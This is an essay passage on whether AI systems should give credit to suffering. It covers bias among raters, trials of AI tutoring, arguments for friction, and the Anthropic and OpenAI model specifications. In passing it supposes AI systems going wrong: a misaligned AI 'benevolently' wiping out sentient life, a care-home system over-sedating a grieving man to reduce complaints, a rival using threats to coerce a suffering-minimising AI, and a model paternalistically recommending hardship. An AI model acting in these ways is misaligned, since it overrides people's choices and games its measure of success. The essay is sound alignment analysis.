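A language model learns from text, and then usually from people who rate its answers. If most of those people have had comfortable lives, the model could learn their opinion of suffering.

The text comes disproportionately from richer places. More than nine in ten people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with roughly a quarter in low-income countries. If Simone Weil is right that afflicted people can't find words for what is happening to them, the text may also lack their accounts, and a model can learn only from what somebody has written down.

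*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained on human ratings were closer to the opinions of well-educated people with high incomes than models without that training. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. Durmus and other colleagues (2023) then used questions from international surveys and found that a model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European countries.

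So comfortable people seem to have too much influence, but neither study was about suffering, and both tested models that are now old. It also isn't clear which way the bias would go. Comfortable people may underestimate agony, as the ice water experiment suggests. But they are also used to painkillers, and may be quicker to recommend them than someone who has never had any.

The people who rate answers are not always comfortable either. OpenAI surveyed some of the contractors whose ratings it used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. But these contractors followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, so hiring more raters from poor countries wouldn't change much if the instructions stayed the same.

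A developer could ask people whose income is near the world median how an AI should respond to them when they are ill or in debt. Some will ask for too little because they have adjusted to their troubles, so the developer would also have to tell them what help is possible. Even so, they would be less likely to mistake deprivation for a challenge than rich people who choose their hardships, such as running marathons.

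### The case for friction

Zohar and colleagues make the most serious argument for keeping some unpleasantness in people's dealings with AI. They define friction as difficulty experienced while pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. They compare an AI user to a visitor who takes a chairlift up a mountain and misses what a hiker gains on the way.

People made similar complaints about earlier inventions. Zohar and colleagues answer that AI is different because it takes over intellectual and creative work and lets people go from an idea to a finished product with almost no thought in between. They also fear a vicious circle in which people's own efforts look feeble beside improving machines, so people try less, lose skill and depend on the machines even more.

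Trials with students show that the danger is real. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group had only their books and notes, another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version instructed to give hints but not the answer. All the students later took an exam without AI.

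| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. This fits the warning in *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* that fluent answers can make learners overestimate what they know. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* reports that students who used generative AI felt less mental strain but reasoned less well.

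Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar software. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those who could not averaged 67 per cent. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

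But the Turkish students who got hints ended up about as good at mathematics as students without AI, even though their practice went most smoothly. If unpleasantness were what taught them, they should have learned least. Presumably they still learned because they had to work out the answers. Their excellent practice scores were a poor measure of how much they had learned.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor that took them through each problem a step at a time. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The study covered only two lessons at a very selective university and tested students straight afterwards, so they may have forgotten some of the material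 later. Still, an easier and more pleasant lesson can evidently teach more.

Zohar and colleagues write that "it is suffering and difficulty that often make life meaningful". Their evidence is mostly about difficulty, such as the finding that people value a task more when it takes effort. The trials support valuing skill as well as today's results, and a system can do that without any credit for suffering. Suppose that a finished essay gives a student 5 units of help today and 1 unit of lasting skill, while hints give her 3 units of help, 6 of skill and 1 of suffering:

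finished essay: 5 + 1 − 0 = 6

hints: 3 + 6 − 1 = 8

The system recommends the harder way, even though it counts her frustration as a downside. If a better tutor could teach her as much without the frustration, the system would recommend that tutor instead.

Designers can add difficulty without making anyone miserable. *Outsourcing cognition* proposes "constructive friction", such as a short delay before the AI's suggestion appears or a question about how confident the user is. These features cause at most a few seconds of mild annoyance.

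Loneliness is a harder case for this argument because it is suffering, not effort. Zohar and colleagues compare it to hunger and pain because it is a signal that prompts people to ring an old friend or accept an invitation. An AI companion may soothe the feeling without providing the human company it prompts people to seek. It also tends to agree with people when a friend would tell them they are wrong.

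This is a good reason not to give a lonely teenager a machine that takes away his wish for company. But loneliness is useful as a signal only if it leads to company. Zohar and colleagues say it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They judge her case differently from the teenager's even though her loneliness may be at least as bad as his. If loneliness were valuable in itself, hers would be worth keeping too. A system that valued friendship and counted loneliness as bad would treat both sensibly.

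Friction also harms some people more than others. A student in Toronto who gets a hint when she wanted an answer can ask her teacher. A farmer in Malawi who urgently needs to know whether a pesticide is safe around his children may have nobody else to ask.

### Sedation and other shortcuts

A developer who accepts that suffering is bad might conclude that an AI should minimise it at any cost. This doesn't follow. If less suffering is all that counts, then

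score = −suffering

and no life can score more than 0. A contented life with one headache scores below a dreamless sleep. The best policy would be to sedate everyone, or to make sure that nobody was left to suffer. Among the dangers of a misaligned AI, jonleighton and david-veldran list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life.

Milder versions of the mistake are more likely. A care home might use an AI system to reduce residents' distress and measure its success by how often they complain. The system could then recommend heavier medication for anyone who cried at night, including a man grieving for his wife. Complaints would fall, but he would have lost his alertness, his chance to mourn and his say in his own treatment.

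Some people have suggested giving an AI a simple goal to fall back on if its main goals fail. Sotala and Gloor describe a problem with choosing the reduction of suffering as that goal. If there were several powerful AIs, a rival could threaten to create suffering in order to control the AI that had this goal. The rival could gain more from the threat if that AI were willing to give up more to prevent suffering.

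A better design treats suffering as one harm to weigh against other harms and goods, and lets people make most decisions about their own lives. If the runner in the snow wants to carry on, the system can warn her about her numb feet, but it shouldn't stop her.

Respect for choice also needs limits. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that gives everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some owners would certainly use theirs to torture others. A person's choices can justify only hardship that falls on her, and only if she understands it and can stop. A severely depressed man who asks for help starving himself because he thinks he deserves it has made a choice, but he needs a doctor.

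### Hardship for oneself and for other people

A monk who wants to pray through the night, sleep on a board and eat one meal a day can reasonably expect help from an AI system. It might suggest how to adjust gradually and mention the signs of malnutrition. The fact that he values this way of life is reason enough to help him. The system doesn't need to believe that his hunger is valuable or ask him to prove that it will make him wiser.

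The case is different when the same monk asks how to persuade the kitchen to serve less food to the novices, some of whom are fifteen. He may sincerely believe that hunger will bring them closer to God, but the novices would be the ones going hungry.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preferences" for people's wishes about what others should have or endure. He argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that governments shouldn't simply add these wishes to the total when they decide what is best. An invented example shows the danger. Suppose that 10,000 believers would each be 0.1 units happier if a dying stranger offered up her pain to God instead of taking morphine, and that going without it would cost her 500 units:

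10,000 × 0.1 − 500 = +500

If 10,000 people wanted a woman in pain to be denied a drug that would relieve it, a system that tried to satisfy as many wishes as possible would withhold the drug, although none of the 10,000 would feel any of her pain.

Religious people could object that a system that ignores these wishes isn't neutral, because it favors pain relief when in doubt, which suits secular people. This is partly true, because a system that has to recommend something can't be neutral about everything. But it still leaves believers free to fast, to refuse morphine and to explain to others why they do. If the dying woman shares their faith and refuses the drug herself, the system should help her explain her decision to her doctors. Some people who find value in human limits also want others to get help, as Pope Leo does when he makes demands on behalf of the poor.

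The difficult cases involve children. A ten-year-old may want to join his family's fast, and many families let children try for part of a day. An AI system could help his mother plan that. If he begs to eat at noon and she asks how to make him hold out until sunset, it should tell her to feed him. Parents do have to impose some hardships, such as injections and homework, but for those they can point to a benefit to the child that nothing gentler would provide.

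### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with large contributions from Joe Carlsmith.

In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as what she wants at the moment, without being paternalistic. Users have the right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can object to such a decision but should then respect it.

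The rule about dependence is that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. When someone comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to.

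This is close to what the friction argument requires. Anthropic mentions supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care, alongside honesty and encouraging genuine connection. It does not suggest that a user gains anything by suffering for that growth.

Reflection, though, is a less reliable guide to suffering than to code. Ruth endorses her cancer on reflection, but Harman's argument shows that her gladness afterwards would not have been a reason to let her get ill. The test for hardship should be whether a person would endorse it beforehand, knowing what usually happens to people who go through it and still able to refuse. Even this test could fail people like the widows of Singur, who had learned to expect very little.

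OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. They should follow a chain of command, which consists of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI takes this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

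Under this approach, a student who asks for a finished essay would presumably get one, unless her school had set up the system as a tutor. But OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, says that a model should also help users make their own best decisions and give critical feedback when appropriate. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

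The two companies' approaches would therefore be vulnerable to different mistakes. If Claude learned to value suffering, its concern for people's long-term good could lead it to recommend hardship they hadn't asked for. A model that follows instructions more closely would be less likely to do that, but its behavior depends more on what users and developers ask for, and some will ask for help making others suffer. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm among its goals, so it doesn't leave such decisions entirely to users.

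Both documents describe what the companies intend. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution, and the only way to find out how the models behave is to test them. A tester could describe the same illness twice, once in a wealthy patient and once in a poor one, and check whether the model was more likely to suggest that the poor patient could learn something from the pain.

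### Four requests

The table compares three systems. One gives credit for suffering, another minimises it regardless of what else is lost, and the third values growth and skill, counts suffering as bad, and respects people's choices about their own lives.

| Request | Gives credit for suffering | Minimises suffering at any cost | Values growth, counts suffering as bad, respects choice |
|---|---|---|---|
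| A healthy man wants to fast for two days for religious reasons | Suggests a longer fast | Tries to talk him out of it | Helps him plan it, checks for risks such as diabetes, and tells him when to stop |
| A student wants to pass a hard statistics course and understand it | Withholds hints so that she struggles more | Does her assignments or tells her to drop the course | Gives hints, asks her to explain her reasoning, and clears up pointless confusion |
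| A woman with advanced cancer is in severe pain | Tells her what she may learn from it | Recommends the deepest sedation available | Helps her ask for better pain relief and decide how drowsy she is willing to be |
| A mother has no money for food until Friday | Sees some benefit in the family's hunger | Accepts anything that stops them feeling hungry | Helps her find food today |

The case for making the student work everything out depends on what she wants. It is weaker if she only needs a certificate for a job and will never use statistics again, though a system still shouldn't help her cheat. Zohar and colleagues would probably add that a student of nineteen should get fewer shortcuts than a researcher of fifty who has already learned to persevere.

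The woman with cancer may want less relief than her doctors can offer. If her daughter is visiting on Sunday, she might put up with some pain to stay awake for the afternoon and take a stronger dose in the evening. The system that minimises suffering would have her asleep when her daughter arrived. The system that gives credit for suffering would approve of her choice for the afternoon, but only because she would be in pain, so it might then argue against the stronger dose.

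The mother's request shows why a system has to count deprivation as well as suffering, since a drug that suppressed her children's appetite would relieve their hunger without feeding them. She needs the address of a food bank that is open today or, if her area has none, a neighbour, school or clinic that can help. Advice about budgeting can wait until the children have eaten, and she may not need it, because people who run out of money before Friday usually have too little to begin with.
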